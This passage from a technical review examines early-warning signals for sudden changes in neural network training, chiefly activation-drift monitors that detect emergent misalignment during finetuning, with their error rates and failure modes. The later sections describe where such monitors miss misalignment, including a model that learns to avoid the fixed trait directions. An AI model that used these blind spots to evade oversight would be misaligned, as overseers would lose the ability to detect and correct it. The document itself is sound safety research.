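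Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the measured misalignment rate has sampling error. With 400 answers per checkpoint, as in Rao and colleagues' tests, the estimate of a true 6% rate has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points on either side. The real margin is wider, because the 50 answers to each question resemble each other. If the rate rises by 0.1 points per step, the step at which a model crosses a 6% threshold would be uncertain by about 23 steps on either side, more than half of the 38-step lead that Arnold and Lörch measured.

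## Rising autocorrelation as a warning of a sudden change in training

The gradient-norm peak was an observation, with no theory of why it should come before misalignment, but there is a theory of why autocorrelation should rise before a sudden change. When a stable state slowly weakens, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and more persistent before the state gives way. Researchers call this critical slowing down and look for it before events such as the collapse of a coral reef or the end of a glacial period. In a training run, however, a routine cut in the learning rate also makes fluctuations more persistent.

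### Slower recovery from disturbances

Let x be the system's displacement from its stable state. In the simplest case it follows a first-order autoregressive process, as a weight does in the quadratic model:

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + ε(t)

Here ε is independent noise with a variance of 1, and φ is both the fraction of a disturbance that survives one step and the lag-one autocorrelation. For φ between 0 and 1,

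variance = 1/(1 − φ²)

recovery time ≈ 1/(1 − φ) steps

A less stable state pulls x back more slowly, so φ is closer to 1, the value at which nothing pulls x back. If φ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the recovery time grows from about 10 steps to 100, and the variance grows from 5.3 to 50.

*A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) explains that in a system with many variables, the quantity that approaches zero is the leading eigenvalue, which sets the rate of recovery in the slowest direction. The other directions can remain as stable as before.

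The theory assumes that an outside influence slowly makes the equilibrium less stable while noise acts quickly, so the system always stays near equilibrium. Training fits this assumption only loosely. If the training data stay the same, the loss surface does too, and only the weights move. An analyst therefore has to treat the slowly moving weights as the outside influence and the other weights as a system near equilibrium. This is plausible late in a long run, but much less plausible in a finetuning run of a few hundred steps that starts far from any minimum.

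### Rolling windows and false trends

The usual test computes the autocorrelation and the variance in a window that slides along the record, after removing any slow trend. It then checks whether each has risen, with Kendall's rank correlation K (usually written τ):

K = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / (all pairs)

Any two windows form a pair, which is rising if the later window has the higher value. K is 1 if the values always rise and −1 if they always fall. For n independent values without a trend, K has mean 0 and variance 2(2n + 5)/[9n(n − 1)]. With 61 windows, the standard deviation is 0.088, so a K above about 0.14 would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

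Overlapping windows are not independent. Suppose each window covers half of a record of independent values. As the window slides across the record, no value is both added and dropped, so the rolling variance moves like a random walk. For a random walk, K has a standard deviation of about 0.49. A test that assumes independence would find a significant rise in roughly four out of ten records in which nothing changes.

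Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, found the same inflation in 400 simulated series from a model of a harvested population, each with 12,000 points and a constant harvest. The share of series exceeding a given K rose from 10% when the windows covered 5% of the record to 40% when they covered half. They recommend a modified test that enlarges the variance of K to allow for correlation between windows. Surrogates from a fitted short-memory model serve the same purpose. Either method can show that a rise is real, but not what caused it.

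Short records cause the opposite error. In another simulation, Chen and colleagues slowly increased the harvest, so K should have been positive. It usually was with 2,000 or more observations, but with 200 or fewer, positive and negative values were about equally common, as they would be if nothing were changing.

### Learning-rate cuts and flatter minima

In the quadratic model, the lag-one autocorrelation of a weight is φ = 1 − ηh and its variance is about V = ησ²/(2h), where η is the learning rate, h the curvature and σ² the variance of the gradient noise. A flatter minimum therefore raises the autocorrelation as much as a lower learning rate does, if h and η fall by the same factor. The table starts from η = 0.01 and h = 1 and gives variances relative to that starting point.

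| Change | Autocorrelation of the weight | Variance of the weight | Variance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate cut tenfold | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature falls tenfold | 0.999 | 10 | 1 |
| Curvature and noise variance both fall tenfold | 0.999 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Batch size raised tenfold | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The second and third rows suggest that if the autocorrelation rises while the variance of the weight falls, the learning rate is the likely cause, and if both rise, the minimum may be getting flatter. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) likewise recommends checking that both measures show similar trends, because a single shock can raise the variance and a change in the noise can alter the autocorrelation.

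Training offers a better check, because the configuration file records the learning rate. Solving the two formulas for the unknowns gives

h = (1 − φ)/η and σ² = 2(1 − φ)V/η²

Cutting the learning rate leaves this estimate of h unchanged, but real flattening lowers it. With momentum β and independent noise, 1 − φ becomes ηh/(1 + β), so the estimate of h must be multiplied by 1 + β.

Zhang, Yang and Tu found that flatter directions also have less gradient noise, so the rule that both measures must rise can miss a change. If the noise variance in one direction falls at least in proportion to its curvature as it flattens, the variance of the weight stays level or falls, as in the fourth row. The rule can also raise a false alarm. Cutting the learning rate to one-tenth and the batch size to one-twentieth doubles the variance and raises the autocorrelation, although the curvature is the same.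 The estimate of h avoids both errors because it doesn't use the variance.

The rule works worse on the loss, because the variance of the loss in this model is η²σ⁴/8, which does not depend on curvature. The rule then cannot distinguish the second and fourth rows, because a learning-rate cut and a real flattening with proportionate noise both raise the loss's autocorrelation and lower its variance a hundredfold.

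The estimate of h can be unreliable for three reasons. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so the effective learning rate can drift while the configured one stays the same. The relative error in 1 − φ also grows as φ approaches 1. With 10,000 steps, the standard error of φ is about 0.0014 at φ = 0.99, which is 14% of 1 − φ. At φ = 0.999 it is 45% of 1 − φ, too large to detect a halving of the curvature. Finally, a window that includes a learning-rate cut contains a jump in the average loss, which can raise the loss's variance and autocorrelation together.

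Autocorrelation falls before one kind of instability. Training diverges when ηh exceeds 2, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the weight's previous distance from it. As ηh approaches 2, the autocorrelation φ falls towards −1 and the variance grows. A monitor that checks only for rising autocorrelation would miss this.

### Collapses without warning and warnings without collapse

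*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that constantly show the signs of critical slowing down but never undergo a critical transition. Training with a smoothly decaying learning rate behaves similarly. If η falls to a hundredth of its starting value, the autocorrelation of a weight near a minimum rises throughout the run, and K is close to 1 whether or not a sudden change is coming.

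Other systems collapse without warning, for example when a large enough random push carries them out of a state that has not weakened. Even when the state does weaken, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that the signs can appear only very close to the tipping point, which may be too late to use them.

The choice of variable matters too. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the usual warning signals can be absent before a collapse, depending on the direction of the system's eigenvectors. In their predator-prey model, two of the three variables showed no warning signal. A later reply, *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?*, attributes the missing signals to the method used to track them and calls for an eigenvalue analysis of the full model.

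A scalar indicator of a neural network is especially prone to this problem because it combines so many directions. Suppose an indicator averages 10,000 directions with equal curvature and independent noise, and the curvature of one direction falls a hundredfold while its noise stays the same. The variance along that direction rises a hundredfold, but the variance of the indicator rises by only 1%. An eigenvalue analysis could find the direction, but it would take far more computation than logging one number.

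Experiments in ecology have also produced disappointing results. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* describes populations sampled every three days while the temperature rose in steps, with a tipping point expected on day 60. The results depended on the window, and thirty-day windows often gave falling trends where theory predicts rising ones. The first thirty days included only ten observations.

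Detectors that learn warning signs from examples can be accurate, but they often fail on systems unlike those they were trained on. In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on three simulated systems. The networks predicted transitions well in the systems they were trained on. On an unfamiliar system, some did almost as well and others did no better than chance.

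### Testing only records that end in a collapse

Researchers often test a warning sign on historical records chosen because a collapse had occurred. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this choice creates a bias. They simulated systems that changed state purely by chance, so no warning was possible, and analysed only the records that ended in a change. Common warning statistics gave too many false positives in these records.

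Selecting records by how they end can raise the measured variance even when the process itself has not changed. For example, a weight may fluctuate around a minimum of constant curvature with correlation time τ. If we keep only the records that happen to end four standard deviations from the mean, the average displacement k steps before the end is 4e^(−k/τ) standard deviations, or about 1.5 when k = τ. The selected records therefore end with a smooth excursion, which raises the expected variance by about 70% in a final window ten correlation times long. In a system that escapes over a barrier, the restoring pull also weakens near the top, which can raise the autocorrelation as well.

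The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. The equivalent mistake here is to find that most collapses follow a rise in variance and conclude that most rises in variance lead to collapse. Boettiger and Hastings found a model-based test less prone to this bias, and note that experiments with replicates avoid it altogether. Researchers can easily replicate small neural networks by training dozens from different seeds. They can also fix the analysis in advance and include runs in which the change never occurs.

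### "Feature Lottery?"

None of the proposals for neural networks described below measures lag-one autocorrelation. They use other quantities that should change as a network approaches a transition. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attaches a small clustering model to a network's internal representation, without letting it influence the network's training. The clustering model describes the representation as a set of clusters that share a precision β, the inverse of their variance. When β is small, the stable arrangement has all the cluster centres at the same point. The centres begin to separate when β passes a critical value,

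β_c = 1/(largest eigenvalue of the representation's covariance matrix)

The indicator is the ratio β/β_c, which can be computed without labels. The transition it tracks is a bifurcation, but the state that loses stability is that of the clustering model rather than the network.

That difference matters in Yang's experiments on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. The ratio passed 1 within the first 34 to 60 steps in all 15 runs. In Yang's standard setup, with a weight decay of 1.0, this was thousands of steps before accuracy on new examples rose, at about step 8,900. But three of the 15 runs had no weight decay, and an alarm based on the crossing would have gone off in those runs too, although they did not grok within 50,000 steps.

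Yang predicts the timing from the indicator and the weight decay together. In a sweep with three seeds per setting, the average delay rose from 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 to 147,167 at 0.1, roughly following a power law with exponent −1.23. The crossing came at almost the same step throughout the sweep, so nearly all the timing information comes from the weight decay, which is chosen before training. The runs without weight decay are also a weaker control than they appear, because they ended at 50,000 steps. Grokking took 88,033 steps on average at a weight decay of 0.2, so longer runs without weight decay might have grokked too.

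In the experiments closest to safety monitoring, Yang trained five image networks on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, disturbing the training of four and leaving one healthy. The training method was DINO, in which a student network learns to match a teacher that is a running average of the student. Two of the disturbed networks collapsed immediately, leaving no time for a warning. A third lacked the step that sharpens the teacher's outputs. The logarithm of its ratio differed from the healthy run's by 0.5 at epoch 2, eight epochs before its clustering accuracy differed by 5%. This network ended at about 25% accuracy, compared with 55% for the healthy one.

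The fourth network used batches of 32 images instead of 256. Its ratio also separated from the healthy run's at epoch 2, with a similar lead, but the network ended at about 70%, well above the healthy one. Yang concludes that the ratio tracks the state of the representation rather than its health. An engineer could use it to detect that a run differs from a reference run, but not to decide whether to stop the run. The comparison also requires a healthy reference run, which a laboratory training one large model wouldn't have.

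Each condition had a single seed, and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing the results, as the paper acknowledges. With only one healthy run, we can't tell how often two healthy runs would differ by 0.5. In a further test, Yang changed the training of a network after two healthy epochs on CIFAR-100. When the teacher stopped averaging, the logarithm of the ratio jumped by 1.9 within one batch. But the training loss swung between 6.93 and 0.16 over the same period, so anyone watching the loss would also have noticed the change.

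### Spectral heat capacity

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning*, look for examples whose losses begin to move together. They reason that a new ability affects many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should start to fluctuate together before the ability works well enough to lower them. If they are right, the signal could reveal a new capability, or a bias spreading through a model, before benchmark scores change.

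The method records the model's loss on each of a fixed set of probe examples over a window of training steps and computes the covariance matrix of these losses. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues. It is low when the losses fluctuate in many independent ways and high when one shared pattern dominates. A second measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are active. The method takes little compute because it needs only the probe losses.

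They tested it on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads (the parts of a language model that let it continue a repeated sequence) and emergent misalignment, and it worked as an early signal in all four settings. But they chose transitions they already knew about and could reproduce, which is the selection that Boettiger and Hastings warn against. Howe (2026) points out in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that they report no lead times, false-alarm rate, calibration or comparison with simpler baselines. A false-alarm rate matters most for emergent misalignment, since harmless finetuning could also make many losses move together.

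The learning rate η could distort this measure too. Near a minimum, the loss on a single example changes roughly in proportion to the displacement of the weights, so the covariances are proportional to η. Cutting η tenfold lowers every eigenvalue tenfold and their variance a hundredfold, and raising η during warm-up has the opposite effect. Rescaling the eigenvalues to sum to one would remove this effect, but not changes in which directions fluctuate most.

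The choice of probe examples is another limitation, which Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge. The measure can only detect changes that affect the losses on those examples. A laboratory worried about an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would have to guess which examples would reveal it.

### Alarms tested on runs without a transition

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) included runs that never grokked. At each step they recorded the probabilities that a small transformer gave to the correct answers on 100 examples. They then fitted a linear model to the recent changes in this distribution and raised an alarm when the linear model's error stayed above ten times its baseline for two windows in a row. On new seeds, the alarm detected four of five grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps (95% interval 142 to 2,426),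 but it also went off in six of the 12 runs that did not grok. On a different set of seeds, the same rule detected no grokking runs.

They also report an AUROC of about 0.93. This is the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen run without grokking, and it equals the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. One of their stricter thresholds caught 40% of the grokking runs at a false-alarm rate of 25%. A curve through that point can have an area of at most 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the 0.93 must have been computed from a different score than the one that triggers the alarm.

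Howe included runs in which the capability could not form. In the main experiment, 45 small transformers were trained on an artificial language, and 30 of them could learn to continue repeated sequences. The other 15 were blocked from learning this: ten were trained on a version of the language without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. The warning sign was the appearance of a previous-token head, a component that induction heads rely on. It appeared a median of 975 steps before the capability and never appeared in the blocked runs. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs by timing equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps.

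The same sign gave false alarms in all ten blocked runs in a second language, where attending to the previous token was useful in itself. Also requiring an early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint removed these false alarms. The combined alarm never went off in any of the study's 33 blocked runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate at about 9% for runs of this kind.

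Training settings affected the gap between warning and capability here as well. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The warning still came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 0.84 over 80 runs. A forecast based on that fraction, fixed in advance, was correct for all five runs at a new learning rate.

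In earlier experiments on grokking, Howe also tried a spectral measure that needs no labels. It gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation but failed a test whose criteria Howe had fixed in advance. It went off in new runs that had learned the wrong structure, and within individual runs it mostly detected the experimenter's intervention. The alarm that worked depended on knowing which component the capability needs. As Howe acknowledges, researchers do not know this for most capabilities of concern, and a laboratory with a single large run has no blocked runs to compare it with.

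## A monitor built on drift along alignment-related directions

An alarm like Howe's would require a component that emergent misalignment depends on, and nobody has identified one. But researchers can find directions inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and harmlessness. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from seven of these directions and tested it more fully than anyone has tested the other indicators discussed here. They labelled every checkpoint by its behaviour, compared the monitor with numbers that are easier to compute, and reported the settings in which it failed.

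### Measuring drift along seven traits

At each layer, a language model turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. In these models the list has about 4,000 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A concept often corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. For example, shifting the activations along one direction makes the model's answers more flattering, and shifting them the opposite way makes the answers less flattering.

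The seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The first three steps below take place once for each model, before finetuning:

1. For each trait, write five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that express it and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one prompt tells the model to be safe and responsible, and its opposite tells the model that it has no safety constraints.
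2. Combine every system prompt with the same 30 questions and record the activations at the last token of the input. This gives 150 vectors for the trait and 150 against it.
3. Subtract the mean of the second group from the mean of the first, and scale the result to length 1. This is the trait's direction, d.
4. At every checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations at the same layer and position. Call this average h(k) at checkpoint k and h(0) before finetuning.
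5. Compute the drift along each trait:

drift(k) = [h(k) − h(0)]·d / |h(0)|

Dividing by |h(0)|, the length of the original average, makes models comparable, since this length varies about 80-fold between them. To choose the layer, Nghiem and colleagues added the directions to the activations at several middle layers and looked for the layer where this changed the model's answers most without making them incoherent. The two groups of activations separated almost perfectly at most layers, so they couldn't use separation to choose.

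The method assumes that directions taken from the original model keep their meaning during finetuning. *Feature Drift* (2026) supports this, reporting that finetuning recombines concepts a model already has rather than creating new ones. *Intrinsic Guardrails* (Aneja, Mittal and colleagues) also found that the geometry of personality traits was highly stable between aligned models and their corrupted finetunes.

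### Calibration and test

Nghiem and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples per run. They trained three seeds for each combination of model and dataset, with 13 checkpoints per run. The 48 calibration runs used four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with a few answers that comply with harmful requests.

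For each model, a separate random forest predicts the misalignment rate from the seven drifts by averaging the predictions of many decision trees. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. This rate is also a single number, but it combines seven measurements, and the forest is fitted to behavioural labels.

The test set had 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three other datasets, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and flagged five of the 251 harmless ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same classification as the original judge of which runs ended up dangerous. Against labels from a separate safety test with 140 prompts, the monitor missed 4.4% of the degraded checkpoints overall, but 20.9% of those from Qwen.

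The test for false alarms was easier than these figures suggest. The monitor never flagged the 12 runs on "evil numbers", which all stayed harmless, but those runs barely changed the activations. The five false alarms came from runs on harmful data, when the model's misalignment rate had not yet crossed 6%.

All 217 dangerous checkpoints came from two datasets, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation about medicine, law and security. Both resemble the bad medical advice in the calibration set. Without related calibration data, the miss rate reached 68.0%. The researchers also cross-validated the forest on the calibration data by fitting it to two seeds and testing it on the third. It missed 8.4% of dangerous checkpoints, a worse result than on the test set, even though it had seen the same datasets during fitting. New datasets should be harder than familiar ones, so the test datasets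 were probably easy.

### One number against seven

The simplest summary of the seven drifts is their main axis, the direction in trait space along which the calibration runs differed most. It accounted for 78.6% of the variance in their final drifts. Movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking.

The table compares this axis with other inputs and shows missed checkpoints for each of the four models. The "seven data-driven components" are the main directions of variation in the raw activations, identified without reference to traits.

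| Input | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma | All misses (of 217) | False alarms (of 251) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait drifts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 (1.8%) | 5 |
| Seven data-driven components | 0 | 0 | 33 | 6 | 39 (18.0%) | 5 |
| Main drift axis | 35 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 41 (18.9%) | 12 |
| Length of the activation shift | 27 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 52 (24.0%) | 5 |
| Training loss | 51 | 7 | 30 | 14 | 102 (47.0%) | 40 |

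The adapter's norm, which measures how much finetuning has changed the weights, missed 50.2%. Like training loss, it responds to any kind of learning.

Two Llama runs had both moved about 0.49 along the main axis on the normalized scale, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation 29.2%. Any rule that uses only the distance along this axis must make the same prediction for both runs, so with a threshold of 6% misaligned answers it will be wrong about one of them.

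Very different changes can give the same score. Suppose, for simplicity, that the axis covers only two traits, weighting harmlessness by 0.8 and helpfulness by 0.6. A model that loses 0.6 units of harmlessness and no helpfulness scores −0.48. So does a model that loses 0.8 units of helpfulness and no harmlessness, although the first change is much more worrying.

The full seven-number profile missed fewer dangerous checkpoints than the main axis alone mostly because of Llama, which accounted for 35 of the axis's 41 misses. On the other three models, the axis missed six and the full profile missed four, though the axis raised ten false alarms on Qwen and the full profile raised two. The size of the advantage also depends on the setup. In an earlier version of the paper, which set the danger threshold at 5%, the axis missed 4.9% of dangerous checkpoints and the full profile missed 2.2%.

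Drift along the honesty direction alone did almost as well as drift along all seven directions, missing six of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (2.76%). But it is hard to know in advance which trait to choose. In the earlier version, Nghiem and colleagues dropped traits one at a time, using only calibration data to choose them. The last one left was helpfulness, which missed 17.9% of dangerous checkpoints by itself. A direction for an "evil" persona, derived with another group's method, missed 3.7% but flagged 25.5% of harmless checkpoints.

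A linear predictor given the same seven drifts missed substantially more than the random forest did, so the profile's low error rate depends partly on the random forest's nonlinear fit to the calibration runs.

### Whether the axis is real and the traits matter

The 78.6% figure looks like strong evidence for a single axis, but the seven directions overlap. Honesty and harmlessness point partly the same way, and both point partly away from power-seeking. If a model drifted in a completely random direction, the covariance between two trait scores would be proportional to the cosine of the angle between the traits' directions. Suppose every cosine is 0.35 in size, positive within the two groups of traits and negative between them. The main axis would then account for

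(1 + 6 × 0.35) / 7 = 44%

of the variance on average, compared with 14% for seven perpendicular directions.

Nghiem and colleagues simulated this null hypothesis with random drifts of the same sizes as the real ones. The observed share was 24.1 percentage points above the null's 95th percentile, which puts that percentile at about 54.5%. They also transformed the trait scores to remove the overlap, and the main axis still accounted for 67.2% to 98.3% of the variance in individual models.

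These results are good evidence that the axis exists, but they don't show that it indicates danger. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far. In another experiment, raising the adapter's rank from 4 to 128 hardly changed the direction of drift, but the average misalignment rate rose from 7% to 29%.

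A monitor might do better with seven numbers than with one, whatever they measure, so another control replaced the alignment traits with seven unrelated ones: verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity. In the earlier version of the paper, the forest missed 2.2% of dangerous checkpoints with the alignment traits, 32.7% with the unrelated traits and 37.4% with seven random directions. The choice of directions therefore matters a lot on these datasets.

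The seven directions may still have little to do with what causes misalignment. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a direction found by subtracting a normal model's mean activations from a misaligned model's. Adding it to a normal model's activations made up to 50% of answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model significantly reduced misalignment.

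In the earlier version of their paper, Nghiem and colleagues compared six published directions of this kind with their own. On average, only 0.34% of the squared length of the published directions lay within the space of the seven traits, within the range expected for random directions. The monitor therefore seems to measure mainly something that accompanies misalignment, and the two could stop occurring together under a different kind of training.

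### Resampling whole runs

Nghiem and colleagues calculated their intervals with a cluster bootstrap because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. They drew 36 runs at random from the original 36, with repeats allowed, kept every checkpoint from each, and recalculated the error rates. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The interval for training loss's miss rate runs from 31.7% to 65.8%, more than two and a half times as wide as the interval of about 40% to 54% we would get if the checkpoints were independent. The 217 dangerous checkpoints therefore give only about as much information about this rate as 33 independent ones would.

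Even the wider intervals don't show how the error rates would change on a new harmful dataset, because the test set contains only two datasets that made these models dangerous. The 36 runs consist of three seeds for each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Seeds of the same combination tend to behave alike, so resampling runs only shows how much the error rates could vary between similar runs. For example, the monitor missed exactly one checkpoint in each of Gemma's three misinformation runs.

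### The same prompts with safe and reckless answers

Nghiem and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each combination of model and dataset to keep the answers coherent. Some of the difference in drift between harmful and harmless datasets could therefore come from the learning rate. It could also come from the subject matter. A matched control removes most of the differences in learning rate and subject matter.

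For this control they used prompts about extreme sports, each paired with an answer that endorsed reckless behaviour and a safety-conscious answer written by GPT-4o. They trained each model separately on 1,000 reckless answers and on the 1,000 matching safe ones, with three seeds each, for 24 runs in total. They applied the existing monitor to these runs without refitting it. The table gives the results at the end of training, with 95% intervals for the size of the drift.

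| Model | Misaligned after reckless answers | Misaligned after safe answers | Drift, reckless | Drift, safe | Reckless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 26.4% | 0.0% | 0.225–0.236 | 0.080–0.086 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama | 22.2% | 0.0% | 0.563–0.574 | 0.401–0.426 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen | 7.4% | 0.5% | 0.271–0.284 | 0.178–0.182 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemma | 21.7% | 0.0% | 0.381–0.400 | 0.113–0.127 | 3 of 3 |

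The monitor flagged none of the 12 safe runs at the end of training. Llama drifted further on safe answers than any of the other three models did on reckless answers, so no single threshold on the size of the drift would work for all four. Qwen's reckless runs were hard to classify because they ended with misalignment rates between 5.6% and 8.3%, close to the 6% threshold. Across all 24 runs, the monitor missed six of 96 dangerous checkpoints (6.2%) and flagged two of 216 harmless ones (0.9%).

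A linear predictor ranked every dangerous Mistral checkpoint above every harmless one, for an AUROC of 1.000, but its predictions were so high that it flagged all 45 harmless checkpoints. A monitor can therefore have a high AUROC and still be useless if its threshold doesn't suit the model.

The safe and reckless answers may still differ in length or style, and Rao and colleagues found that answer length affected their results. Even so, this is the kind of harmless comparison the gradient-norm peak still lacks.

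### Lead time and cost

The monitor gave almost no advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the first dangerous checkpoint. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and after it in four. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so when the two fell at the same checkpoint, the alarm could have been a few steps early or late. The Llama runs on risky financial advice had the longest average lead, at ten steps.

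Park and colleagues observed a rise in made-up facts that gave an earlier warning on medical data but was misleading on mathematical data. Detecting that rise also requires generating answers, which this monitor does not need.

The monitor's advantage is that it takes little compute to run. At each checkpoint, the model only has to process 115 prompts, without generating answers for a judge to grade. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to decide when to run a full behavioural evaluation.

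However, calibration requires a lot of behavioural testing. For each model, it took 12 training runs and 72 prompts at each of the 156 checkpoints, or 11,232 answers in total. Monitoring 12 short runs directly would take the same number of answers, so the monitor reduces behavioural testing only once a laboratory has used it on more than 12 similar runs of the same model. Evaluations triggered by its alarms raise that threshold.

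### New training methods, models and starting points

Full finetuning updates all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on adapters to 36 fully finetuned runs of the same four models. At the old 6% threshold, the seven-trait monitors missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints, and the monitor using the main axis with a linear predictor missed 48.4%.

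Drift along the axis built up over about 60 steps with adapters but reached its final level within ten with full finetuning, where the predicted misalignment rates were too low. A threshold of 3.5% would have reduced the random forest's misses to 8.9%, with 2.6% false alarms. But finding that threshold required behavioural labels from the fully finetuned runs, which a laboratory would not have before testing those runs.

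A lower threshold may not fix every case. The "evil numbers" data was harmless when used to train adapters, but full finetuning on it gave Llama a misalignment rate of 9.3%. At the old threshold, all six combinations of inputs and prediction method missed 23 dangerous checkpoints in that setting.

Results on larger models were inconsistent. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of Qwen2.5 14B, even though the smaller Qwen was one of the four. The same forest caught all 49 dangerous checkpoints of Phi-4 14B, whose family was not represented in its calibration data, with 7.4% false alarms. Recalibrating on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. Without recalibration, a linear predictor missed only 34.5%, although the forest had outperformed it on familiar models. A forest can only average misalignment rates from its calibration data,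 so it is unreliable when a new model's drifts look different.

The monitor also failed when the model was already misaligned at the start. The researchers merged an insecure-code adapter into Mistral, giving it a misalignment rate of about 7%, and then finetuned this model in nine further runs. The original monitor never raised an alarm. Drift measures change from the starting model, so it starts at zero even when that model is already misaligned.

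Recalibration helped only partly. At thresholds of 5% to 15%, the new monitor flagged every harmless checkpoint. The best balance was near 22%, where it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of harmless ones. But the cutoff for calling a checkpoint dangerous had also risen to 22% misaligned answers, so a checkpoint with 20% counted as harmless.

The comparison between the one-number and seven-number alarms reversed on long runs. During 626 steps of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, misalignment stayed below 6%, but the activations kept drifting. An alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of these harmless checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues then built a classifier from the distance along the axis, the step number and the distance per step, and added a long harmless run to its calibration data. This reduced false alarms to zero on three models and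 2.8% on Gemma.

A classifier of the same type that used all seven drifts flagged 95.0% of the harmless checkpoints on Llama, 46.7% on Qwen and 33.3% on Gemma. Calibration used only one long harmless dataset, so the extra inputs probably led the classifier to fit peculiarities of that dataset.

The simpler classifier caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice, but with little margin. It raised an alarm when the predicted probability of danger exceeded 50%. With a 60% threshold, it would have missed 26.4% of the dangerous checkpoints on one model.

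### Settings without a test

All of these runs used supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also found emergent misalignment in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Nobody has tested whether drift follows the same pattern under reinforcement learning. Nghiem and colleagues tried direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, but it did not make their models misaligned, so those runs could not show whether the monitor detects misalignment.

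No model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters, and the monitor needs access to activations, which most commercial interfaces do not provide. The labels mostly come from answers to a standard set of open-ended questions, so the results may not carry over to forms of misalignment that those questions don't reveal. Dangerous checkpoints made up 46% of the test set. Schreiber and Goldstein describe emergent misalignment as far from universal, and where dangerous checkpoints are rarer than in the test set, a larger share of the monitor's alarms would be false.

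The monitor also has not been tested on a model trained to keep the monitor's predicted misalignment rate low. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that after training against an internal detector, linear probes fitted from scratch could still recover the property the detector tracked. That result is encouraging, but Nghiem and colleagues' monitor keeps its seven directions and its predictor fixed rather than refitting them, so a model could learn to avoid drifting along those directions while becoming misaligned in other ways. Refitting the monitor would require new behavioural labels.

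## Requirements for a scalar monitor before it is used

The monitor built on seven trait drifts has smaller gaps in its validation than the other indicators, but it has gaps too. Nghiem and colleagues compared it with training loss and adapter size, but not with the gradient norm, which a training program can log with almost no extra computation.

| Indicator | Claim | Checks passed | Checks failed or not reported |
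|---|---|---|---|
| Slope from detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) for one weight in the quadratic model | Long-range dependence (known to be false) | Straight-line fit; shuffled surrogates | Local slopes; short-memory surrogates |
| Hurst exponent of gradient noise (Tan and colleagues) | Fractional noise | Estimator tested on artificial series; five seeds | Order of the series; short-memory alternatives |
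| Activation exponent (La Quang and colleagues) | Memory in each layer; early sign of convergence | Series and time axis defined; scoring constants varied | Calibration at 25 to 58 points; repeated seeds; a version that works during training |
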